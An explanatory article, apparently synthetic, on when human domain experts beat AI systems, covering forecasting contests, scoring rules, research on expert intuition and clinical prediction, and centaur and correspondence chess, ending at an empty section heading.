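# When Domain Expertise Beats General Reasoning in Human Versus AI Contests

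## What does it mean for an expert to beat a more general system?

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill that a person acquires through long work in one field, such as radiology, chess or computer security, whereas general ability carries over to many fields. For decades, researchers and companies have set human experts against computer programs, first in games and later in medical diagnosis, forecasting, hacking competitions and paid work. For most of that time, the programs were narrower than the human experts. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts both as superhuman at their single task and describes a clear trend towards general-purpose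 systems.

That trend reversed the roles in the old contest. A general model is an AI model that handles a very wide range of tasks. Today these are mainly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Compared with such a model, both a radiologist and a chess engine are narrow. A system can be more capable in general and still be worse at any one task. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" scale allows for this by grading narrow and general systems separately, according to the share of skilled adults they outperform. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version that places the chess engine Stockfish at the top narrow level, above all humans, but lists no general system yet at even the level of the median skilled adult.

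### Three different contests

People use "expert beats AI" for at least three kinds of contest, and a result in one of them says little about the others.

Some of the most closely watched contests between human specialists and general models are in forecasting, because the field has a recognised elite. These superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts across many subjects. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than GPT-4.5, the best language model in its sample. A contest like this measures whether long practice still produces better answers than broad training does, for a particular model on a particular date.

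A specialised system, meaning a program built or trained for one task, can also compete against a general model, with no person involved. Chess shows why the specialised program may win. An engine stores the board and the rules explicitly, so it always works from a legal position. A language model receives the moves as text and has to track the pieces itself. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, surveyed recent chess research and found that 18 of 28 studies of language models examined whether the model could keep to legal moves and a consistent board. An engine's win over a language model should not reassure human players, who lost to engines long ago.

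In the remaining contest, a person with a tool competes against the tool alone. Chess players call this person a centaur if they use a computer program during play and decide the final move themselves. A centaur can beat the program without being the better player overall, as long as they improve on its choices in some positions without spoiling them in others. So even if a model diagnoses better than doctors, a doctor using the model might still do better than the model alone.

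Many real entrants are hard to classify as either general or specialised. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* placed a system from the company Cassi AI at the top of its leaderboard. Cassi's software breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models and uses another language model to turn them into one number. Software like this, built around a general model, is called a scaffold. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, scaffold included, because that is what people will actually use. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Any claim that "the general model" won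 therefore has to include a description of the scaffold.

### Augmentation and synergy

A person with a tool can look successful or unsuccessful depending on the comparison. Let P stand for performance on some measure, H for the human alone, A for the AI alone and H+A for the two together. Then

- augmentation means P(H+A) > P(H);
- synergy means P(H+A) > max(P(H), P(A)).

Working with an AI counts as augmentation if the person does better with it than without it, and as synergy if the pair also does better than the AI alone. Synergy is much harder to achieve than augmentation when the AI is already strong.

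*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows the difference between augmentation and synergy. People trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw an AI's prediction. The AI alone was right 73% of the time. Seeing the prediction raised human accuracy by 14 points, which is augmentation, but there was no synergy because the pair was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The same experimenters ran the same design on pictures of birds, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair beat both the people and the AI working alone, which is synergy.

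An experiment that never tests the AI alone can show augmentation but not synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis*, but only 171 included a measurement of the AI alone. The average pattern was the same as in the hotel reviews.

### Elo ratings and Brier scores

Chess players and, more recently, AI developers use Elo ratings, which turn a record of results into a number that predicts future ones. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

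E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For equal players d is 0 and E is 0.5. For a gap of 400 points the power of ten is 10^(−1) = 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. After each event a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score.

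The rating has meaning only within the pool of opponents that produced it, and for AI systems it can be unstable. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied ratings on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. Evaluators work out where a model would have finished among the human entrants and calculate the rating that predicts that rank. DeepSeek's developers first reported a rating of 2,029 for their R1 model, and a later report gave 1,530 for the same version. Under the rating formula, that gap would mean the model should take about 95% of the points in a match against itself. In their own tests, Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of contests alone could change a model's rating by as much as 1,122 points.

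The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but announces p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

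In the October 2025 comparison, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. These averages are hard to interpret without knowing the questions. Suppose only 5% of the events in a set of questions happen. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events and answers "5%" every time will average 0.0475 and appear to beat the superforecasters. This is why *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) sets each model's score beside the base rate and compares two models only on questions that both have answered.

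ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, has also changed its scale. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), since March 2026 it has used a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the mean Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Higher scores are now better, so a B of 0.081 becomes about 71.5 and a B of 0.101 becomes about 68.2.

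### How a contest can mislead

Correctly calculated scores can still mislead if people and AI systems are tested under poorly matched conditions. The most obvious mismatches are in time and tools, and *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they matter by giving people and 20 AI models the same questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, 13 of the 20 models outperformed them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only 6 models did, though the models had not changed. The paper also reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

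Even the generous version may have been unfair to people. On questions about tiny details in large pictures, participants with unlimited time got 61% right, whereas the question set's creators had published a human score of 99%. The two scores are only loosely comparable because the formats differed. However, the participants could not zoom in, and Kang and colleagues suspect that some of the details were too small to see on the screen.

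Whether AI beats people also depends on which people it is compared with. In October 2025, the general public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd place on ForecastBench, well behind many language models, while superforecasters still ranked ahead of every model. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the human baseline. That seems reasonable for measuring general intelligence, but it is the wrong baseline for testing whether specialists keep a lead.

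Comparing a team with an individual causes subtler problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post objected that it compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is typically more accurate than any one member's forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the superforecasters worked largely alone even though forecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Both objections can still be right, because taking the median of forecasts made separately gives the human side some of the benefit of having many forecasters without letting them improve their forecasts through discussion.

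Good Judgment also objects that the human data are old. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with the AI systems of 2026. The institute concedes that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

A model's training data may also have included the test. Chess is highly vulnerable to this because the internet is full of annotated games and opening theory. Some researchers now use Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, to find out how much of a model's skill remains. In forecasting, the problem arises with questions about past events. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or its search tool may return a misdated article that reveals it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, casts doubt on several claims of human-level forecasting partly for this reason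 and recommends live tournaments on future events instead.

Finally, a test's designers can choose questions because AI fails them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this openly in *Humanity's First Exam* to study failures on easy tasks. They kept a starting question only if at least one model on a panel had got it wrong and at least three out of four people had solved it. Questions chosen this way can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. The selection also raised the average person's score, from 80% on the candidate questions to 91% on those kept. The five best models, tested later, still answered 96% to 98% of the full set correctly on a single try. The human figure covers only the starting questions, while the models' figure includes variants of them, so I would not rely on the exact gap. But the average person did not come out ahead, even though the selection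 favored people.

### Parity is weaker than equality

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters, meaning that it could not detect a difference in accuracy from its data. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be roughly a 41% chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one in the direction tested. This does not mean there is a 41% probability that they are equally accurate, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality when the data are few or noisy.

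Suppose one chess player wins 60% of decisive games against another in the long run. In a match of 20 such games, the most likely result is 12 to 8, which gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 81%. Because that interval includes 50%, the match would count as parity even though one player is stronger. After 400 games at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 55% to 65%, which excludes 50%. To support a claim of equality, the organisers would have to say in advance how small a difference they regard as negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

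### Why the contests bear on oversight

Oversight means checking, judging and correcting what an AI system does. The most straightforward reason to expect a person to be good at it is a human advantage, meaning a measured lead over AI on a stated task. A doctor who diagnoses better than a model, for example, is well placed to correct the model's diagnoses. But Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that a person who overrules a much stronger system has few chances to improve its decisions and many to make them worse, though the same person may still be valuable for setting goals or handling exceptions. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect, from the contrast between the hotel-review and bird tasks, that people who are less accurate than an AI are also worse at deciding when to trust it. The contests do not test this hypothesis directly, because they measure who produces the better answer, whereas an overseer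 has to recognise a bad one. Checking a finished sudoku takes far less skill than solving it, but checking a diagnosis may take nearly as much skill as making one.

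## When does specialist knowledge make people better judges?

Psychologists were comparing experts with novices and with simple formulas decades before language models existed. Their results help predict where people should have an advantage over AI, and why that advantage is often narrower than one would expect from a person's job title.

### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters could look at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory, which weaker players could not do. The masters spent their time on better moves than weaker players did, though they did not seem to search through more moves.

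Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. The middle-game positions came from real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On average the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces from real positions at random. The master's lead disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

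Chase and Simon argue that short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but that for a master one item can be a familiar group of pieces, which they call a chunk. A player who holds five chunks of four pieces remembers 20 pieces. The master does not simply have a better memory, because a random board has few familiar groups and the master has to remember it piece by piece like everyone else. The chunks seem to be general patterns rather than memories of particular games. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions, but scored nearly as well on the unrecognised positions (79%) as on the recognised ones (83%).

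Three players is a tiny sample, and later experiments found that strong players do keep a small edge on random boards. But the main result has held up, and it suggests that expertise can be narrow even within one field. In Chase and Simon's endgame positions, which had only 12 to 15 pieces, the master remembered about one piece more than the amateur. An expert whose skill consists largely of recognizing familiar patterns should lose much of that skill when those patterns are absent. Researchers who test language models on shuffled chess positions rely on similar reasoning.

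### Two conditions for trusting intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong. The two expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

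Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, as in chess. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern, and the pattern supplies the answer. This can work only under two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
- The expert must have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

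Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because infection changes a baby's appearance and behaviour in fairly regular ways and nurses soon find out whether the baby was ill. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. When researchers went through specific cases with them, the nurses identified cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

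Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and the price would reflect the news. Years of practice can't teach someone to recognise a cue that isn't there. Practice may still make them more confident, since some traders will do well by luck and mistake their luck for skill.

Feedback can also be quick but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands and so infected them, which made his predictions come true.

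Most professions include some tasks that practitioners judge well and others that they judge badly, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may understand a company's business very well but not know whether its shares are cheap. In an earlier review of research on experts, the psychologist James Shanteau listed fields where they did well, such as astronomy, livestock judging and chess, and fields where they did badly, such as clinical psychology, stockbroking and intelligence analysis. Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists.

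Experts' confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they judge well. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. For AI contests, "doctors" or "analysts" is therefore too broad a category, because a result on one of their tasks may not carry over to another.

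### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs up the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. The predictions were about things like students' grades and how prone patients were to violence. Although the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, they were more accurate in almost every study.

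Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled the much larger literature that followed. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than people, and they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula won in 63 of the 136 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and 65 showed no difference. The formulas' clearest wins included predicting job turnover and suicide attempts, and diagnosing throat infections. People did as well as the formula in nearly half the studies, but because the formula costs almost nothing to run, a tie is weak support for using an expert.

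Kahneman and Klein found no study in which a formula beat clinicians because it used a strong cue they had overlooked. Most of the tasks were noisy and had many weak cues, which gives a formula an advantage because it applies the same weights to every case. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much this consistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

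A made-up example shows how a copy can beat the original. Suppose a clinician roughly follows a rule whose predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the true outcomes. The clinician gets tired and distracted, so the actual judgments correlate only 0.8 with the rule. If the departures from the rule are pure noise, the judgments' correlation with the outcomes is

0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The model keeps the rule and drops the noise, so it scores 0.4.

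But experts' departures from a formula need not all be noise, and Meehl gave the standard example of one that isn't. Suppose a formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to be included in it, yet this one settles the question. The expert does better here by knowing one decisive fact that the formula lacks, not by weighing the usual evidence better.

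It is hard for experts to tell a broken leg from a hunch. Imagine a formula that gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert who reverses ten of them. If the formula was wrong in eight of those ten, the total rises to 86. If it was wrong in only three, the expert corrects three mistakes and makes seven new ones, so the total falls to 76. The expert has to be right in half of the reversals to keep the total at 80. If clinicians could reliably pick out broken legs, and these were common, clinicians should have beaten the formulas in more than 8 of the 136 studies. Genuine broken legs are probably rare in routine work, or experts mistake too many ordinary cases for them.

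### Experts who forecast politics

Politics is a hard test of expertise because the cues are weak and the feedback is slow. Over almost two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, among them economists, political scientists and journalists. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all of the experts.

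Experts were also no more accurate within their own specialty than outside it. This result is stronger evidence against the value of domain expertise, because the people compared had similar education and differed only in whether they knew the subject.

The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book on the project, so the common summary that "experts are useless" goes too far. Random guessing is also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because the questions were hard and the answer options already excluded anything absurd, which limited how wrong a guesser could be. Gardner and Tetlock think knowledge helps up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, after which a doctorate adds very little.

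Forecasters who drew on many sources and readily changed their minds did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. Regular scoring may also help. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions, find out within days whether they were right, and are among the best-calibrated professionals that researchers have studied. Events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But even with this feedback, their forecasts become less accurate beyond a few days ahead because the weather is chaotic.

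### Specialists against superforecasters

Tetlock's later work identified the superforecasters, who could then be tested against specialists in the specialists' own fields. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found "overall performance parity" between the two groups.

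Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), reports that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. As in Tetlock's earlier study, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

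The specialists looked better than the superforecasters on AI. Across four questions about AI progress, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. On whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. On climate questions, the specialists did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the specialists by more. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both subjects, which put them closer to the outcome on AI and further from it on climate technology. With so few questions, we can't tell whether the AI specialists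 had insight into AI or whether specialists are generally optimistic about their own fields.

It is still unclear who is right about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views of the long-term risks. Nobody has had feedback on a forecast about 2100, so neither group meets Kahneman and Klein's second condition.

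### Where special knowledge should help

Regular patterns and good feedback can make someone an expert, but they don't guarantee that the expert will outperform a machine. A program that learns from data also needs regular patterns and known outcomes, and it can train on far more cases than a person will see in a career. In highly predictable settings, Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do better because people's attention lapses.

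According to Kahneman and Klein, building a good algorithm requires the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. An experienced person may have a better chance of beating the algorithm where one of these is missing, for example on a rare kind of case or soon after the rules of a system have changed. Even then, the expert needs some relevant experience. Firefighters who had learned on ordinary buildings had no store of patterns for a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding on its steel. Good experts can sometimes notice that a case fits nothing they know, and slow down.

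Private or local information is the other likely source of an advantage. A nurse at the bedside may notice something that nobody has entered in the records. But such information helps only if it predicts the outcome. When lenders replaced loan officers' personal impressions of applicants with formulas based on objective data, decisions became faster and fairer.

This advantage should be smaller against a general model than it was against Meehl's formulas, because a language model can read a sentence about a broken leg and adjust its answer, which a formula with three variables cannot do. A person's private knowledge is then an advantage only until someone types it in, or where it is hard to put into words, as it was at first for the nurses.

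Chess gives human experts almost none of these opportunities. People can become so good at it because its patterns are regular and its feedback is clear, but both players see the whole board and the rules never change. By this reasoning, chess should be one of the first fields where human experts lose their lead.

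## Did a person with a chess engine ever play better than the engine alone?

Chess engines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but for some years after that a person with an engine could probably still beat an engine alone. The evidence comes from tournaments rather than controlled experiments, and it suggests the advantage was small. By 2017 an engine without human help could win a tournament that was also open to people using engines.

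### Advanced Chess and freestyle chess

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried out a new form of chess, which he called Advanced Chess, in León, Spain. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games in which both could consult the engine Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, so the computers may have cancelled out his advantage in calculation. But because both players used an engine, the match could not show whether a player using Fritz was better than Fritz alone.

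Freestyle chess removed most of the remaining restrictions, letting entrants play online with any computers, any number of helpers, or no human judgment at all. The best-known series, the PAL/CSS tournaments, began in 2005 with about 50 teams in the qualifier. Two versions of the supercomputer Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, joined for the main event, but neither reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and the only engine playing unattended lost to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

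Four days later two amateurs won the tournament. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, from New Hampshire, entered as ZackS and had American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) noted that some grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points above the winners. Under the Elo formula, a player that much weaker would be expected to score about a third of a point in 100 ordinary games.

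Kasparov drew a general lesson from this in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*. He wrote that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. People now call this Kasparov's law.

The 2005 result supports only part of that claim. Two modest players, competing as ZackS with three ordinary computers, beat grandmasters who also had computers, and Hydra failed to win despite its processors. But the teams differed in their engines, hardware and opening preparation as well as their process, and nobody entered ZackS's computers without the two players. Calling a process better because the people using it won is also circular. ZackS won the final with one win and three draws.

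ZackS had also won both the qualifier and the main event by a full point, so its victory was not pure luck. Its later record was good but not exceptional. In June 2007 it came 54th of 112 in the main stage of the sixth tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). The rating list published the next month placed it 33rd of 118 regular entrants after 65 games. Cramton did reach the 2008 final under another name, ChessBase reported.

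Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that centaur teams consistently took first place in the eight PAL/CSS tournaments from 2005 to 2008. How much this shows depends on how many engines entered alone. In the sixth tournament, about half the entrants in the main stage let their engines play automatically, probably a record, and engines took five of the ten places in the final. Centaurs therefore had no visible advantage in the main stage, which was won by Mission Control, a 32-processor computer running the engine Rybka by itself.

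Mission Control then scored only 4 out of 9 in the final. A team led by Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka, won with 6. Still, Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the fourth-placed player, who finished half a point behind Rajlich, made his own decisions in only two of his nine games and left the rest to his engine.

### What the people did

Much of the human contribution came before the game. Engines normally begin from an opening book, a stored set of moves they play without calculating. A person can study an opponent's habits and prepare a line that leaves the book at an awkward moment. In the decisive game of the 2005 final, ZackS switched to an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Players gained 15 seconds per move, and after 16 moves the team had two minutes more than it started with, while Dobrov had used several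 minutes. Preparation may also explain why centaurs did better in finals, where they knew all their opponents in advance, than in open events that announced pairings at short notice.

During the game, Cramton and Stephen usually picked up to three candidate moves, analysed different ones separately and then compared the results on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. According to ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they had learned how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position. In the decisive game, nearly every engine rated a quiet pawn move highest at one point, but Cramton and Stephen chose a queen move because it would force Dobrov's queen to a worse square before he could advance his central pawns. In an earlier match, however, they argued over a promising position, missed the best continuation and lost the advantage.

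A person could also exploit the limit on how far ahead an engine searched. If a sacrifice pays off just beyond that limit, the engine counts only the lost material, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. In the 2007 final, a centaur team led Mission Control into a sharp opening and then played a fairly new move outside the engine's opening book. The engine kept playing quickly, and its search reached the refuting sacrifice two or three moves too late. Mission Control resigned after 26 moves.

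People could also help an engine by choosing which moves it spent time analysing, as a missed win from 2014 shows. Black had a winning queen check, but several engines rated the position as a draw. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, says that the player trusted the engines, chose another move and drew. On a four-core computer, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to give the check even a tiny advantage, and Stockfish took three minutes to find the check. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish needed only about half a minute to find the winning rook sacrifice.

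Human operators also made mistakes that an engine playing alone would not make. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, reviewed the same tournament and found five games in which a blunder had clearly changed the result. Three of the blunders were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves, and only one was an engine bug.

### How large was the advantage?

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 provides the best direct comparison. Thirty entrants each played 29 games, and before every round they could choose to play as a centaur (a person using an engine) or let an engine play alone. Arno Nickel, the tournament director and a longtime promoter of freestyle chess, tallied the games between centaurs and engines from the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, scoring 53.5 points from 96 games.

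The centaurs scored 55.7% over the 96 games, equivalent to an advantage of about 40 Elo points. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from just under 50% to about 62%, so the result narrowly counts as parity. The centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Weighting the two colours equally reduces their score to 54.4%, or about 30 Elo points.

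Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Nickel infers that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing from it. Against Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful computers, the centaurs won 4 games, lost 4 and drew 22. Their whole lead therefore came from games against other engines, some of which probably ran on slower machines.

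A human team, Intagrand, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points, ahead of the runner-up, Alvin Alcala, with 19.5 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand had four members, including a specialist in opening books, whereas Alcala played alone (Ang, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, 2014).

Three years later, in the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur came third. One tournament isn't enough to show that people had become a handicap, but no engine had won outright in the PAL/CSS finals, and the 2014 margin was already small. If people did improve on engines, the evidence comes from 2005 to 2014, 8 to 17 years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue.

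### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives people much more time to contribute, with several days per move on average, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. Early results were mixed. Nickel, who is also a correspondence grandmaster, used computers in a series against six engines and lost overall, but he beat Hydra twice and drew once in 2005. In ICCF's *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, Simon Hradecky described an opponent who seemed to trust Fritz 8 in a drawn endgame, made the capture it recommended and lost.

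Wins have since become rare. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which began in 2020, with two wins and 14 draws, and needed a tie-break to finish ahead of three others. The crosstable in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) shows 119 draws in 136 games. Steffen Bock, who finished last, lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 were draws.

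Edwards nevertheless argues that human planning mattered. He thinks engines are weakest when the pawns are locked and a plan takes dozens of moves, and when several moves have almost the same evaluation. His best example is a 2017 win against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards played a bishop move that engines rejected, even after days of calculation, because it appeared to lose a knight. Once he made the computer analyze a bishop sacrifice four moves later, its evaluation showed that White was winning. Edwards had written a book about that sacrifice. Chase and Simon studied this kind of recognition in chess masters, and Edwards used it here to choose which line the engine should analyze.

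The example is less helpful for judging later engines. In August 2020 Stockfish added a neural network for evaluating positions, which made it much stronger. Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that the new engines changed everything. One of his two wins in the world final came from a clerical error, and the other was against Bock, whom all of the top twelve beat. His most ambitious plan in the final, against Sergey Osipov, required Black to advance a particular pawn. Edwards spent 37 moves forcing it forward one square. He believed he could force it forward another, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew after 119 moves.

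Edwards also gives evidence that hardware mattered. His two servers could examine nearly 100 million positions a second. He blames the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept it from getting powerful computers, and he says he beat the Russian champion partly because the champion had weaker hardware.

The opposing view is that good engines now draw from any reasonably balanced position, whoever is directing them. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one user says human assistance has been "pretty much useless" since engines adopted neural networks. Another says that Stockfish's developers stopped testing new versions from balanced openings in June 2023 because so few games had a winner that the tests wasted computing time. The tests now start from positions chosen to favour one side. The discussion also includes the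 example of a world championship final in which every game was drawn except those decided by a participant's death.

One user objected that the earlier rounds of the championship still produced winners even though the players there had the same engines as the finalists, which would mean that the person still matters. But those games were played between 2017 and 2020, mostly before the change to Stockfish, and players with the same software may still differ in their hardware or in how carefully they enter moves.

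### Why draws alone do not settle it

Draws between two centaurs could mean that neither person adds anything to the engine, or that both add about the same amount. They could also mean that an improvement was too small to change the result, because a player can make slightly inferior moves and still draw.

If a person's help turned 2 of every 100 draws into wins and never caused a loss, the expected score would rise from 50% to 51%, a gain of about 7 Elo points. Each player in the 32nd world final had 16 games, so this help would add about a third of a win on average. Six wins without a loss would be reasonably strong evidence that the person helped, since six decisive games between equal players would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. At this rate, six wins would take around 300 games.

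A better test would pit an expert using an engine against that engine alone, with equal hardware and total thinking time. Each game would start from a position that favours one side, and the contestants would play each position twice, swapping colours. Since set positions take away the person's choice of opening, a second series should let both sides choose, with the engine playing alone given a good automatic opening book. The organisers should also record every move on which the expert overruled the engine and later check whether the change helped. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes a contest in which a grandmaster used an older engine against a newer one. A loss there could just mean that the grandmaster failed to make up for weaker software.

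Including a novice and a simple program that steps through promising lines and has the engine analyze them again would also help. If the program did as well as the expert, the improvement would come from extra searching rather than chess knowledge. Few researchers have measured such things. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only 7 of 84 recent chess studies evaluated synergy between people and AI.

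### Which skills does a centaur need?

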